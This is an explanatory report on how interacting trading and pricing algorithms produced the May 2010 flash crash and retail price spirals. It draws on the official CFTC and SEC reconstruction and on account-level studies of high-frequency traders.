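# Flash crashes and price spirals: harm from interacting trading and pricing algorithms

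## Trading and pricing algorithms, and what makes a harm a joint one

Trading and pricing algorithms are computer programs that buy, sell or set prices by rule, with no person approving each step. They usually do routine work, such as splitting up a pension fund's order or keeping the price of one fund in line with another's. Occasionally, several of them together have produced prices that nobody wanted and no single rule specified. In financial markets, the result can be a flash crash, a very fast, deep fall in prices that largely reverses within minutes or hours. On a retail site, two sellers' programs can drive a price up by raising it in turn. Both depend on how an electronic market arrives at a price and how little market data each program uses.

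### How an electronic market matches orders

For each thing it trades, an electronic exchange typically keeps a limit order book, a list of all outstanding offers to buy or sell, sorted by price. Such books match buyers and sellers in more than half of the world's financial markets, according to the survey *Limit order books* (Gould, Porter and colleagues, 2010). Each entry, called a resting order, is an offer to buy or sell a certain quantity at a stated price, and it stays on the book until someone accepts it or its owner cancels it. The bid is the highest price any resting buyer offers, and the ask is the lowest price any resting seller will take.

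Someone who wants to sell can therefore either add an order to the list and wait, or accept the best bid already there. *Latency and liquidity provision in a limit order book* (2015) describes the trade-off. An order that matches on arrival, called a market order, is sure to trade at once but never gets a better price than the best one waiting. A resting order may get a better price but may never trade.

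The exchange's matching engine pairs incoming orders with resting ones by a fixed procedure. This report often refers to the market for the E-mini, an electronically traded futures contract whose value follows an index of 500 large US companies. Each contract was worth about 50,000 dollars in May 2010. In this market, the best-priced resting order trades first, and among orders at the same price the oldest trades first, as Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues explain in *The Flash Crash*. Some other markets divide each trade proportionally among everyone waiting at that price, a rule that *Empirical Study of Market Impact Conditional on Order-Flow Imbalance* (2020) reports from money markets.

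Under either rule, an incoming order that is too big to fill at the best price moves to the next price, and so on until it is filled. Traders call this walking the book. Each trade happens at the resting order's price, so, as *Empirical Limitations on High Frequency Trading Profitability* (2010) points out, the incoming order gets progressively worse prices as it goes deeper into the book.

Suppose the resting buy orders for a share are 500 shares at 10.00 dollars, 300 at 9.99 and 200 at 9.98, and the next buy order is for 1,000 shares at 9.50. Someone sells 1,000 shares at once for an average of just over 9.99 dollars each, so this seller loses very little. The next seller has only 100 shares and gets 9.50 for each, nearly five per cent less than the price of the trade before. The smaller order caused the sharp drop, but only because the larger one had used up all the higher buy orders.

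Liquidity, the amount one can buy or sell at once without moving the price much, ran out here. Resting orders supply it and market orders use it up.

There is decent evidence that real prices jump in the same way. In *What really causes large price changes?*, Farmer, Gillemot and colleagues analysed London Stock Exchange records one order placement or cancellation at a time. The size of a single market order was essentially unrelated to how far the price moved. Large moves came when there was a gap in the order book just behind the best price, so even a modest order could use up the best quote and leave the next one far away. *Large stock price changes* found similar evidence in US trading records from 1997 and order book records from 2002. It attributed price moves of more than five standard deviations mainly to a low density of resting orders rather than to heavy trading.

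The finding is not universal. *Stylized facts of price gaps in limit order books* (2014) reviews later work, including a study of Chinese shares in which the size of the trade did matter, along with the gaps, the distance between bid and ask, and the quantities waiting. The London result about size also concerns orders taken one at a time. A seller who sends thousands of small orders in a row may be the very reason the book has thinned, even if no one of those orders looks large. (Farmer and colleagues do think that gaps explain price changes over longer periods as well.)

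Exchanges let traders cancel resting orders, so a program can help a price collapse without selling anything, by withdrawing its own buy orders. *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies* (2019) notes that frequent cancelling can make an order book's behaviour complicated. Kirilenko and colleagues report that everyone in the E-mini market could see every completed trade and the quantities on offer up to ten price steps on either side of the last trade, but not who was behind an order. A program that detects a wave of selling therefore cannot tell from the feed whether it comes from one fund with much more to sell or from a thousand people with nothing left to sell.

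### The kinds of program

An execution algorithm splits a large order into small ones and sends them to the market by a fixed rule. Pension funds and asset managers use these algorithms to get a good average price, and the investor picks one from a drop-down menu with a few clicks, according to the CFTC, the US regulator of futures markets. The rule may depend on the time or on how much everyone else is trading, as well as on how much of the order is left. It may ignore the price altogether. The algorithm behind the sale of 75,000 E-mini contracts on 6 May 2010 aimed at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, without regard to price or time, in the words of the official report that Kirilenko and colleagues quote. A volume rule like this counts trades between two programs passing the same contracts back and forth as much as purchases by someone who means to keep them.

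High-frequency traders are firms whose programs trade very often, hold positions briefly and keep them small. The programs use the order book and the stream of trades to predict where the price will be a moment later. The firms ignore an asset's long-term value because they will not hold it for long. Kirilenko and colleagues used records of every account that traded the E-mini from 3 to 6 May 2010, over 15,000 in all, and grouped the accounts by how they traded. On the three days before the crash, an average of 15 accounts in their high-frequency group did 34 per cent of the trading. About 2.4 million contracts were traded on a typical one of those days, but the group's combined position never exceeded roughly 4,000 contracts on any of the four days. About half of the group's volume came from accepting other traders' resting orders, and it bought a disproportionate share of the last contracts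 offered at a given price just before that price rose.

A market maker stands ready both to buy and to sell, and earns the difference between the two prices. A market-making program does this by keeping resting orders on both sides of the book. It responds to the current price and its own inventory, so when it has bought too much, it tries harder to sell. Its most important feature here is its inventory limit, the largest position it will hold before selling off, whatever the price is doing. It has no way to ask why people are selling to it. The other intermediary accounts in the E-mini data, about 189 a day, did a further 10 per cent of the trading and never held more than about 1,500 contracts between them. They tended to buy in the same seconds as the price fell, as the textbook market maker does, whereas the high-frequency group tended to buy in the same seconds as it rose. The two groups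 are not sharply distinct, however, because Kirilenko and colleagues separated them purely by how often an account traded, and nobody in that market had a duty to keep quoting prices when conditions worsened.

Arbitrageurs buy something where it is cheap and sell the same or a matching thing where it is expensive, which ties the two prices together. The standard pair is the E-mini and SPY, an exchange-traded fund (a fund whose shares trade like a company's) that tracks the same index. If the E-mini drops below SPY, an arbitrage program buys E-minis and sells SPY until the gap closes. The program acts only on the gap, so it makes the same trades even if both prices are far too low. This is useful on most days, but it also spreads heavy selling from one market to the other. *Cross-Asset Market Order Flow, Liquidity, and Price Discovery*, a working paper from the US government's Office of Financial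 Research, found a positive but short-lived link between the flows of orders in the two markets, and described trading across them as a channel through which a shortage of liquidity can spread.

Repricing bots operate in online marketplaces, where sellers post prices and there is no order book. A bot sets its owner's price by applying a formula to competitors' prices, for example by going a little below the cheapest rival or a fixed percentage above. The simplest formulas use only those prices and leave out what the goods cost, what they usually sell for and whether anyone is buying, unless the owner adds a limit. Posted prices can also change without any sales, so an absurd price can keep climbing, whereas on an exchange it costs somebody money as soon as a trade takes place at it.

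### What makes a harm a joint one

Each of these programs is reasonable on its own. A firm that caps its inventory is being prudent, and an investor who spreads a sale over an afternoon is doing what a careful broker would advise. But each program's output is input for others. When one program sells, the price falls, and a second program sells in response, which changes the price that the first one reacts to. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, call this a feedback loop, which can either damp a disturbance or amplify it, and they use the 2010 crash as a leading case. They warn more generally that errors which would be acceptable in isolation may compound when many agents interact. They also stress speed, because competition pushes trading programs to act much faster than the people overseeing them, who may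 notice the loop only after it has ended.

A joint harm is one that several programs produce by acting on one another, and that none of them would have caused running alone in ordinary conditions. The programs need not communicate or be of different kinds; they need only draw on the same resting orders or track the same prices. Every trading program has to trade with somebody, so "alone" here means that the other automated programs are absent and people are buying and selling as on a normal day. The definition specifies "ordinary conditions" because almost any sale will do damage in a market with no buyers, and counting every such sale would make the definition too broad.

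Real cases are messier than this, and three questions help to sort them. They are a home-made device, drawn from no statute or standard:

1. Did each program do what its maker specified?
2. Would any one of them, alone in ordinary conditions, have done the harm?
3. Would changing a single one of them have prevented it?

In a hypothetical market, resting buy orders are so sparse that every sale of 1,000 shares lowers the price by one dollar. Two owners hold 10,000 shares each, and each uses a program to limit losses. Program A sells 1,000 shares when the price falls to 100 dollars, and again at 98, 96, 94 and so on. Program B does the same at 99, 97, 95 and so on. When the price slips to 100, A's sale lowers it to 99, which triggers B, and B's sale lowers it to 98, which triggers A again. After twenty sales, both owners have sold all their shares and the price is 80.

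Both programs did what their makers specified. Alone, A would have sold once, moved the price to 99 and stopped, and B would not have sold at all, so the harm is a joint one. Changing either program could have prevented most of it. If B's owner had spaced its steps three dollars apart (99, 96, 93), the fall would have ended at 97. If A's owner had done the same (100, 97, 94), it would have ended at 98. The answer to the third question can therefore be "yes" for two programs at once, which is one reason to doubt that a "yes" settles who is to blame. Not every change would have helped. If B's owner had matched its steps to A's, both programs would have sold at 100, 98 and 96, and the price would have dropped two dollars at a time.

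If a coding error makes a program sell a thousand times more than its owner intended, and those sales would have crashed the price even on a quiet day with only people on the other side, the harm is not joint. A smaller error can do nothing by itself but still set off a chain reaction among programs that are working as designed. In that case the harm is joint, even though one program is faulty. The third question is the hardest to answer for a real event, because nobody can rerun the same afternoon with one program changed. The evidence has to come from trading records and models, which can give conflicting answers.

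The two main cases are the US stock market crash of 6 May 2010, which lasted about half an hour, and a 2011 price spiral in which two booksellers' bots priced a biology book at $23.7 million. The evidence on these and similar events comes from an official reconstruction, account-level trading records, case reports, models, experiments with learning agents, and the record of safeguards that exchanges and regulators have tried.

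## The official reconstruction of 6 May 2010

The main official account of the crash is the CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates US share markets, and the CFTC regulates US futures markets. Staff from both agencies wrote the report, dated 30 September, for a joint advisory committee. The two commissions took no position on its conclusions. According to the report, a large automated sale of E-mini contracts reached a market already short of buyers, and other programs' reactions made the shortage much worse. The fall then spread to individual shares, where many firms' programs had stopped trading.

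### How the staffs put the day together

The CFTC and SEC staffs had a great deal of data but found it hard to use. In *Examining the Causes and Lessons of the May 6th Market Plunge*, Schapiro (2010), the SEC's chairman, told a Senate subcommittee two weeks after the crash that more than 17 million trades in listed shares had taken place between 2 and 3 p.m. alone. She said that investigators of the 1987 crash could concentrate on separate transactions in one or two markets, whereas an order in one share could now set off programs in other shares and futures within milliseconds. In the CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), published on 18 May, the staffs warned that data collection was neither standardised nor fully automated, and that further work might substantially change their results.

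The E-mini futures market was easier to reconstruct than the stock market, so that part of the report is more reliable. The E-mini trades on a single platform, run by the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, and the CFTC receives a record of every trade that includes the account on each side, whereas shares trade on many exchanges and private venues at once.

The staffs had to ask firms why they acted as they did. In a statement that the CFTC (2010) released with the report, the chairmen of the two agencies described the work as going through the data, interviewing market participants and reconstructing events.

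Trading records show who traded, how much and at what second, but they do not contain the programs' code. The staffs could describe the sell program's rule exactly, but they had to infer what the high-frequency traders' programs were doing from the trades and the interviews. The records also do not show what would have happened without the sale, so any claim that it caused the crash is a judgement.

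Outsiders are in an even weaker position, because the law generally forbids the CFTC to disclose more about individual traders. Kirilenko and colleagues had the account records, but the official reconstruction of E-mini trading drew partly on an early version of their paper, so the two sources are not independent.

All times below are Eastern Time, as they are in the staffs' reports. (Kirilenko and colleagues, when they quote the official report, mark 2:32 p.m. as Central Time, which would put the start of the sale an hour later. The E-mini's exchange is in Chicago, which probably explains the slip.)

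### A nervous day with thinning order books

Markets opened on 6 May to bad news about European government debt. The cost of insurance against a Greek default rose, and at about 1 p.m. the euro began to fall sharply against the dollar and the yen. Around the same time, the New York Stock Exchange's automatic slowdowns in trading of individual shares became much more frequent than usual. By 2:30 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, was down about 2.5 per cent. The VIX, an index of expected market swings, had risen 22.5 per cent since the open.

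In May the staffs called the early trading "significant, but not extraordinary" for a down day, but in September they called the day unusually turbulent from the start. The difference in tone matters a little, because the worse conditions were before the sale, the less evidence the crash provides about how the same programs would behave on an ordinary afternoon.

The order books had also thinned. Resting orders to buy E-minis fell 55 per cent, from nearly 6 billion dollars early in the morning to 2.65 billion by the early afternoon. Resting orders to buy SPY fell from about 275 million dollars to 220 million. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, a trade-press summary of the official report, attributes the decline to investors and trading firms holding back because market conditions worried them.

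The coming sale was worth about 4.1 billion dollars, one and a half times the value of all the resting buy orders in the E-mini at that point. Resting orders refill as new buyers arrive, so a seller with a whole afternoon would not be expected to stay within that total. But the sale did depend on new buyers arriving at a reasonable pace.

### The sell program

At 2:32 p.m. a large investor, which the staffs identify only as a mutual fund complex, started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts. It wanted to hedge shares it owned, since a short position in index futures gains value when the market falls. Press reports named the investor as Waddell & Reed Financial, a fund manager in Kansas. According to a New York Times article quoted in the blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010), Barclays Capital supplied the algorithm, but Waddell & Reed set its parameters. The firm said it sold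 because it feared the European crisis would spread to the United States.

An investor with an order this big can enter orders by hand, use an execution algorithm, or engage an intermediary to arrange a single large trade or manage the position. The staffs present this as a choice about how much human judgement to involve. The fund chose an algorithm that targeted 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, without regard to price or time.

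In the twelve months before the crash, only two single-day sell programs in the E-mini had been as large as the fund's sale on 6 May or larger, and the fund had run one of them itself. In that earlier program, it combined manual trading over the course of a day with several algorithms based on price, time and volume, and took more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts. On 6 May it completed the whole sale in about 20 minutes. That sale was the largest net change in any trader's daily position in the E-mini since the start of the year.

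The staffs rely on this comparison. It is reasonable, but it uses only one earlier sale, which differed in method as well as speed and took place in a different market.

On the three days before the crash, traders exchanged about 2.4 million contracts a day in the 405 minutes that Kirilenko and colleagues studied, or nearly 6,000 a minute. At 9 per cent of that volume, the fund would have sold about 530 contracts a minute, and the sale would have taken well over two hours, which is still fairly quick. It took 20 minutes because the 9 per cent rule tied the fund's selling rate to market volume, which was about seven times as high during the sale.

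### The crisis in the E-mini

The staffs describe the crash as two liquidity crises, one in the E-mini and one in individual shares. In the E-mini, three groups absorbed the early selling: high-frequency traders and other intermediaries, investors who wanted to own the contracts, and arbitrageurs. The staffs think the high-frequency traders and other intermediaries probably bought the first batch. The high-frequency traders built up a net holding of about 3,300 contracts, close to their usual combined maximum of three or four thousand.

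Between 2:41 and 2:44 the high-frequency traders sold about 2,000 contracts aggressively, meaning that they accepted other traders' bids instead of waiting for buyers to come to them. In net terms, they sold less over this period than the sell program did in an average minute, since the program sold about 2,700 contracts a minute between 2:32 and 2:45.

While the high-frequency traders sold those 2,000 contracts, they traded nearly 140,000 in total, over 33 per cent of the market's volume. That was close to their share on the three previous days, so in one sense they were behaving normally. But the sell program set its pace by total volume, so it sent orders faster as volume rose. The staffs remark that buyers had arguably not yet absorbed the orders it had already sent.

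Suppose a trading firm is holding as many contracts as it wants and sells ten of them to a second firm. The second firm is also close to the most it wants to hold, so it sells them to a third, and so on until the contracts have changed hands ten times. The record now shows a volume of 100 contracts, which looks like a busy market, but the ten contracts still have no lasting owner. A program that sells 9 per cent of volume responds by selling nine more.

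From 2:41 to the end of 2:44, the E-mini fell by about 3 per cent. SPY fell by about the same amount, because arbitrageurs who bought the cheap E-minis sold an equivalent quantity of SPY or the individual shares in the index. Firms that traded across the two markets confirmed this to the staffs in interviews.

Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49 per cent of total volume, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The staffs called this a "hot-potato" effect, because the same positions were passing rapidly back and forth. The E-mini fell a further 1.7 per cent in those 15 seconds, to its low of 1,056 points.

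If 27,000 contracts were 49 per cent of the volume, total volume in those 15 seconds was about 55,000 contracts. At 9 per cent of volume, the sell program would have had to sell nearly 5,000 contracts over the next minute in response to those 15 seconds alone. At 2:45:28, fewer than 1,050 contracts of resting buy orders were left in the E-mini, less than 1 per cent of the morning's figure.

About a quarter of the morning's resting buy orders in SPY remained, or 600,000 shares, equivalent to about 1,200 E-mini contracts. The E-mini's buy side had been more than 20 times as deep as SPY's in the morning, but by the low it was shallower.

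The CFTC and SEC staffs suggest that prices may have been moving so fast that investors and arbitrageurs were either unable or unwilling to place enough buy orders. It is impossible to determine which from trading records, because they do not include traders' reasons for not placing orders.

The staffs also totaled the buying and selling by what they call fundamental traders, who trade to build up or reduce a position rather than to pass contracts on. Between 2:32 and 2:45, fundamental sellers sold more than 80,000 contracts net, while fundamental buyers bought only about 50,000. The selling was about 15 times its level in the same 13 minutes of the previous three days, and the buying was about 10 times its level.

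The sell program accounts for about 35,000 of the 80,000, a little under half. That leaves 45,000 contracts from other sellers, which is still more than eight times the usual total. So a good many other people were trying to get out at the same time, although some of them may have been selling because the price was already collapsing. (The records show that the selling coincided, but they can't show which of these sellers would have sold anyway.)

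Kirilenko and colleagues found that the high-frequency traders and other intermediaries never held more than 6,000 contracts between them, so most of the remaining 30,000 contracts must have gone to arbitrageurs and other traders outside those groups. The arbitrageurs offset their purchases by selling SPY and shares, which passed selling pressure from the futures market to the stock market.

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to rise, and SPY followed.

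The sell program continued until about 2:51. It had sold 35,000 contracts on the way down, so it must have sold the other 40,000 or so in the six minutes after the low, at more than twice its earlier rate, while buyers were willing and prices were rising quickly. This is hard to reconcile with any account in which the size of the sale is enough to explain the fall. The staffs' account can accommodate it, because it puts a lot of weight on the loss of liquidity, but it is one reason the cause of the crash has remained in dispute.

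### The crisis in individual shares

Share prices followed futures prices with a short delay. According to Schapiro, the Dow was down about 3.9 per cent at 2:42, then lost a further 573 points in five minutes and reached its low at 2:47, more than a minute after the E-mini had started to recover. The low was 9.16 per cent below the previous day's close, not quite enough to trigger the market-wide trading halt. The Dow then regained 543 points in about a minute and a half.

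Individual shares behaved much less uniformly. At about 2:45, just as the E-mini was starting to recover, many of the firms that normally supply resting orders in shares stopped doing so. The sudden fall in the index had taken prices past the thresholds at which their programs automatically paused to let traders and risk managers assess the situation before continuing.

People at these firms then had to decide whether to restart, and they gave the staffs a number of reasons for hesitating:

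- The prices might be wrong, because of faulty data.
- Further trading might breach the firm's limits on risk and position size, or add to the day's losses.
- Exchanges might later cancel some of the trades, which would leave the firm with a one-sided position that it had not chosen.
- The firm's systems might not cope with the number of trades and orders.
- Since prices of so many kinds of securities had fallen together, something catastrophic might have happened that they had not yet heard about.

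The trading programs were reacting to prices, and for a few minutes people had little else to go on either. A firm that saw everything falling could not tell whether the cause was a terrorist attack or other firms' programs.

Some firms widened the gap between their buying and selling prices. Others offered smaller quantities, and a significant number withdrew completely. Some returned to manual trading but could follow only a few securities, because volume had risen nearly tenfold. High-frequency traders in shares traded more as volume grew and, like most others, were net sellers as the market fell. After that, some kept trading while others cut back or stopped.

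These reasons come from interviews, and the firms had an interest in presenting their withdrawal to regulators as prudent. But Schapiro had separate evidence that they withdrew, because many trades took place at prices that no active buyer would have quoted. She also said the firms may have acted appropriately under the rules of the time, since a firm may have concluded from its risk models that staying in the market was too dangerous.

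Retail orders made things worse. Normally, a large share of small investors' orders never reaches an exchange, because dealers called internalisers buy from and sell to these customers on their own account. On 6 May many internalisers stopped doing this and sent most or all of the orders to the public exchanges, where they competed for whatever resting orders were left.

Many of them were stop-loss orders, which instruct a broker to sell if a share falls to a stated price. An investor with a share worth 40 dollars might set the stop at 36, expecting to get about 36 for it. But this kind of stop-loss order becomes a market order once the price reaches the stop, so when there are hardly any bids, it can sell at the lowest bid in the book, however low that is.

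Some orders on 6 May traded against stub quotes, which nobody expected to be filled. Market makers had to quote prices to buy and sell continuously, and a firm that did not want to trade could meet this duty by bidding one cent and offering at 100,000 dollars. The matching engine filled orders at these prices as it would at any other. Sellers received as little as one cent a share and buyers paid as much as 100,000 dollars. Schapiro gave the example of a share that opened above 40 dollars, traded at a penny and closed above 40 dollars again. The share price of Procter & Gamble, one of the largest companies in the country, fell by about 36 per cent before recovering.

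In their preliminary findings, the staffs reported that short sales, meaning sales of shares the seller has borrowed or will have to borrow, made up about 70 per cent of the trades against stub quotes between 2:45 and 2:50, and about 90 per cent in the next five minutes. It seems odd that so many short sellers would accept a penny a share. The September report puts more weight on retail orders, including stop-loss orders. These accounts don't necessarily conflict, because a dealer can sell short on an exchange to fill a customer's sell order.

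Exchange-traded funds were hit hardest. They made up about 70 per cent of the US-listed securities in which exchanges later cancelled trades. More than a quarter of all exchange-traded funds temporarily lost over half their 2 p.m. price, though bond funds were mostly unaffected. The problem lay in the trading of the funds' shares, since the funds operated normally and had no difficulty calculating the value of their holdings at the close.

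Between 2:40 and 3:00, investors traded about 2 billion shares for over 56 billion dollars, and more than 98 per cent of the shares changed hands within 10 per cent of their 2:40 price. But about 14 per cent of all securities fell at least 10 per cent below their 2:40 price at some point. The extreme prices were spread across many securities, with little trading in each.

In May the staffs were also examining the exchanges' rules. When a price moved far enough, the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in that share and switched to a manual auction. Some people suspected that this had sent orders to other exchanges where buyers were scarcer, while others thought the slowdown had attracted buyers. In the minutes before 2:40, two exchanges had also stopped sending orders to a third, NYSE Arca, under a rule that allows this when an exchange repeatedly fails to respond within a second. Arca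 denied having any fault that justified it. In their September summary, the staffs did not include either practice in the main chain of events.

By 18 May they had found no evidence of a typing error, computer hacking or terrorism, though they said they could not yet completely rule these out.

### Recovery and cancelled trades

As people checked their data and systems, buyers and sellers came back, and by about 3 p.m. most securities were trading at sensible prices again. By 3:08 the E-mini was nearly back to its level before the drop. The Dow closed 3.2 per cent down on the day, a large loss, but much smaller than at its low that afternoon.

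After the close, the exchanges and FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, agreed to cancel every trade made between 2:40 and 3:00 at a price 60 per cent or more away from the last price at or before 2:40. The decision covered over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities (326, according to Schapiro).

The cut-off was severe for investors whose trades fell just inside it. If a share had been worth 40 dollars at 2:40, a sale at 16 dollars was void but a sale at 17 dollars stood. An investor whose stop-loss order went through at 17 dollars lost more than half the share's value, while one whose order went through at a cent lost nothing because the sale was cancelled. FOW points out that many trades at badly depressed prices remained valid. The rebound in principle undid most of the paper losses, but it did not help people who had sold near the bottom and whose trades stood.

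Cancellation also affected how firms behaved during the crash. A firm might buy 1,000 of those shares at 15 dollars, the kind of purchase that stops a price from collapsing, and sell them a few minutes later at 35, expecting to make 20,000 dollars. If the exchanges cancelled the purchase that evening but not the sale, the firm would owe 1,000 shares it did not have. Buying them at 40 would leave it with a loss of 5,000 dollars. Firms did not know on the day where the exchanges would set the threshold for cancelling trades, so the purchases that did most to stop the fall were also among the riskiest. Many told the staffs that the process behind the 60 per cent rule was opaque, and that uncertainty about cancellations affected their willingness to supply orders.

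### The lessons the staffs drew

The staffs' main lesson is that one large automated sale can trigger extreme price moves in a market already under strain, particularly if the program does not take price into account. They add that execution programs and trading algorithms can interact in ways that quickly use up liquidity, and that high volume is not a reliable sign of liquidity when prices are volatile.

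The official reconstruction gives good evidence that the sell program and other traders' activity were connected. The times and volumes fit together, and the 9 per cent rule explains why the program would sell more as others traded more. The evidence that the sale triggered the crash is weaker. It is mostly that the sale was very large and came first, but other sellers were unusually active in the same minutes and the order books had been thinning since the morning.

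The staffs also called for harmonised rules for futures and shares, because arbitrage had carried the fall from one market to the other and each regulator oversaw only one of them.

The staffs also looked closely at market data. They did not believe that delays in the data were the main factor, but their interviews showed how much firms' decisions depended on whether they trusted the prices they saw.

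The lesson about trading pauses concerns a different interaction from the one in the E-mini, where programs reacted to each other's trades in a loop. In shares, each firm had its own threshold for pausing. The same fall in prices took many firms past their thresholds at nearly the same time, and their buy orders disappeared together. This could happen without the firms responding to each other. The staffs note that one firm's withdrawal would hardly have mattered, but that a liquidity crisis can develop when many withdraw at once. Each firm had designed its pause for a market in which other firms would still be trading, and could not know how many of them had set their programs to stop at about the same point.

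## What trading records say about the cause of the 2010 crash

The official reconstruction links the sell program to the fall in the E-mini, but leaves open how much of the fall the program caused and how much high-frequency traders added. In a June 2010 survey, over 80 per cent of US retail financial advisers already blamed the day's volatility mainly on "overreliance on computer systems and high-frequency trading", according to an early draft by Kirilenko and colleagues.

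Several groups of researchers have studied the day's trading records, and they disagree about the cause partly because they had different data. Some had records that identified the account behind each trade but left out orders that never traded, while others had records of every order that didn't identify who placed it.

### How the researchers sorted the accounts

The most complete evidence on who did what comes from a 2017 study by Kirilenko and colleagues. For each E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, they had data on the two accounts, the price, the quantity, the time to the nearest second, and which side accepted the other's resting order.

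Nobody in the E-mini market had an official title such as "market maker", so they had to sort the accounts by behaviour. They first looked for intermediaries, which buy and sell all day without building up much of a position. An account had to pass three tests on its trading from 3 to 5 May:

1. It traded at least 10 contracts on at least one of the three days.
2. Its position at the end of the day averaged no more than 5 per cent of the number of contracts it had traded that day.
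3. During the day, its position typically strayed from that closing level by no more than 0.5 per cent of its daily volume.

An account that traded 10,000 contracts a day could therefore end the day with a position of up to 500, and that position could typically vary by only about 50 during the day. The 16 intermediaries with the most trades formed the high-frequency group, and the rest formed the market makers. The cutoff is at 16 because the 17th account traded far less than the 16th. On average, a high-frequency account traded about 30 times as often as a market maker.

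The remaining accounts fell into three types. Small traders traded fewer than 10 contracts in a day. Fundamental buyers and sellers ended the day with a net position of at least 15 per cent of their volume. The rest were opportunistic traders, a mixed group that probably includes most of the arbitrageurs.

The researchers assigned accounts to the two intermediary groups using the days before the crash. Had they used behaviour on 6 May, any firm that lost control and accumulated contracts would have dropped out of its group, and the remaining firms would have had small positions because of the sorting. The small positions on 6 May are therefore a real finding. The researchers sorted the fundamental and opportunistic groups afresh each day, so the sorting itself could shape how those groups appear to behave. A trader who bought during the crash and held until the close counts as a fundamental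 buyer, whatever the reason for buying.

### The same behaviour with a different result

On 6 May, the intermediaries kept to their usual position limits, about 4,000 contracts for high-frequency traders and 1,500 for market makers. During the fall, fundamental sellers sold 33,944 more contracts than fundamental buyers bought, over five times the intermediaries' combined limit. Opportunistic traders bought most of the excess.

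This shows that the intermediaries reached their usual limits. The researchers separately tested whether the intermediaries also started to behave differently. For each group, they related the change in its position in a given second to the price change in that second and in each of the previous 20, allowing for the position it already held.

On the three days before the crash, when the price rose by one tick (a quarter of an index point, the smallest possible change), the high-frequency group bought a net total of about 32 contracts in the same second, while the market makers, which cushioned price moves, sold about 14.

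Kirilenko and colleagues then asked whether these reactions changed between 2:32 and 2:45:28 p.m. on 6 May. For the high-frequency group, only one of the 21 price reactions changed by a statistically significant amount, and the same-second reaction hardly changed. The market makers' same-second reaction fell from about 15 contracts per tick to about one, and a second after a price fall they now sold about 11 contracts for each tick of the fall. Over the full 20 seconds these changes roughly cancel out, so the market makers had not become sellers overall, but they had largely stopped trading against price moves as they happened.

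The more important finding is that the high-frequency traders behaved that afternoon as they did every day, contrary to the popular explanation that they had done something unusual, either attacking the market or withdrawing from it. They habitually sold into falling prices and got rid of contracts whenever they held too many. On an ordinary day this does little visible damage, because someone else soon buys the contracts. On 6 May there were not enough buyers, and the same habits pushed the price down further. This is what one would expect of a joint harm, so inspecting those 16 accounts' trades on 5 May would have revealed nothing out of order.

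The data can't rule out some change in how the group reacted to prices during the fall. The fall lasted only 808 seconds, and the estimate of the group's same-second reaction has a margin of error of about 14 contracts per tick either way. A change of ten contracts per tick, a third of the normal reaction, could easily have gone undetected. Price changes also explain only about 2 per cent of the second-to-second variation in the group's position. The figures combine 16 accounts, so one firm could have switched its program off while another sped up.

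High-frequency traders changed their behaviour after the five-second pause. They normally bought about 31 contracts for each tick the price rose in the same second, but during the recovery they sold about nine. If anything, they acted more like ordinary market makers while the price was recovering than while it was falling.

The high-frequency group also sold disproportionately just before the price fell. On the three earlier days, it did 34 per cent of all the selling into the best bid, but 55 per cent of the selling that used up the last 100 contracts before the bid fell. On 6 May the figures were 26 and 39 per cent. The group still sold ahead of price drops, but its share was smaller because opportunistic traders were selling much more than usual. The 2011 draft by Kirilenko and colleagues reports that the high-frequency group made even more money on 6 May than on the earlier days, while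 the slower intermediaries appear to have lost heavily.

### Missing orders and changing conclusions

The account records contain only completed trades, so if a program cancelled a thousand resting buy orders at 2:44, the records would look the same as if it had never placed them. This is a serious gap, because buy orders had almost disappeared from the market. The study can show that the high-frequency group kept trading as before, but not whether its members were among those who withdrew their bids.

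Kirilenko and colleagues changed how they described their result. In the May 2011 draft, they wrote that high-frequency traders "did not trigger the Flash Crash" but had worsened volatility by how they responded to the selling. In May 2014, they wrote that these traders "did not cause the Flash Crash, but contributed to it" by demanding to trade immediately, ahead of everybody else. The published abstract says only that these traders' trading pattern did not change when prices fell. In the published version, they also state that they draw no causal conclusions from the link between positions and prices, because each affects the other.

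The main figures are much the same in all three versions of the study, which differ mostly in interpretation. The drafts contain a stronger theory, in which fast traders take the last contracts at each price, raising costs for slower market makers and leaving the market less able to absorb shocks. The 2014 draft explains that this cost could not be estimated directly because the CFTC had ended academic access to the data after the first results were published. Anyone who cites the study to clear or blame high-frequency traders should say which version they mean.

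### Was the sale big enough?

Many people doubted that one investor's order could move such a large market by 5 per cent. Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters* describes the order as large but basically unremarkable, and notes that Waddell & Reed had been executing similar trades for decades. (Given how few sales of that size the CFTC and SEC staffs found, "unremarkable" is a bit strong.)

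The doubt rests on a rule of thumb that selling 1 per cent of a market's total value lowers the price by at most 1 per cent. By that rule, the sale should have lowered prices by at most 0.03 per cent. Kyle and Obizhaeva (2023), in *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, argue that the rule is very inaccurate in very active markets, where a day's trading corresponds to many months of trading in a single share. They estimated a different formula from about 400,000 orders in US shares that institutions placed between 2001 and 2005 when moving portfolios from one manager to another.

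The formula starts from a benchmark share, with 40 million dollars of trading a day and a price that typically moves 2 per cent a day. Selling 1 per cent of a day's volume in it lowers the price by 0.05 per cent. To apply this to May 2010, one makes three adjustments:

- The stock and futures markets together traded about 6,600 times as much as the benchmark share, after inflation. The formula uses the cube root, 18.75.
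- Prices typically moved 1.07 per cent a day instead of 2 per cent. The formula raises the ratio to the power of four thirds, which gives 0.434.
- The order was 1.49 per cent of a day's combined volume instead of 1 per cent, so the last factor is 1.49.

Multiplying 0.05 by 18.75, 0.434 and 1.49 gives a predicted fall of 0.61 per cent. That is 20 times what the rule of thumb gives but only about an eighth of the actual fall, which the paper puts at 5.12 per cent. Other assumptions about volatility and about how closely the markets are linked raise the prediction to 2.91 per cent at most. The paper applies the formula to five historical crashes, and the prediction falls furthest short for this one.

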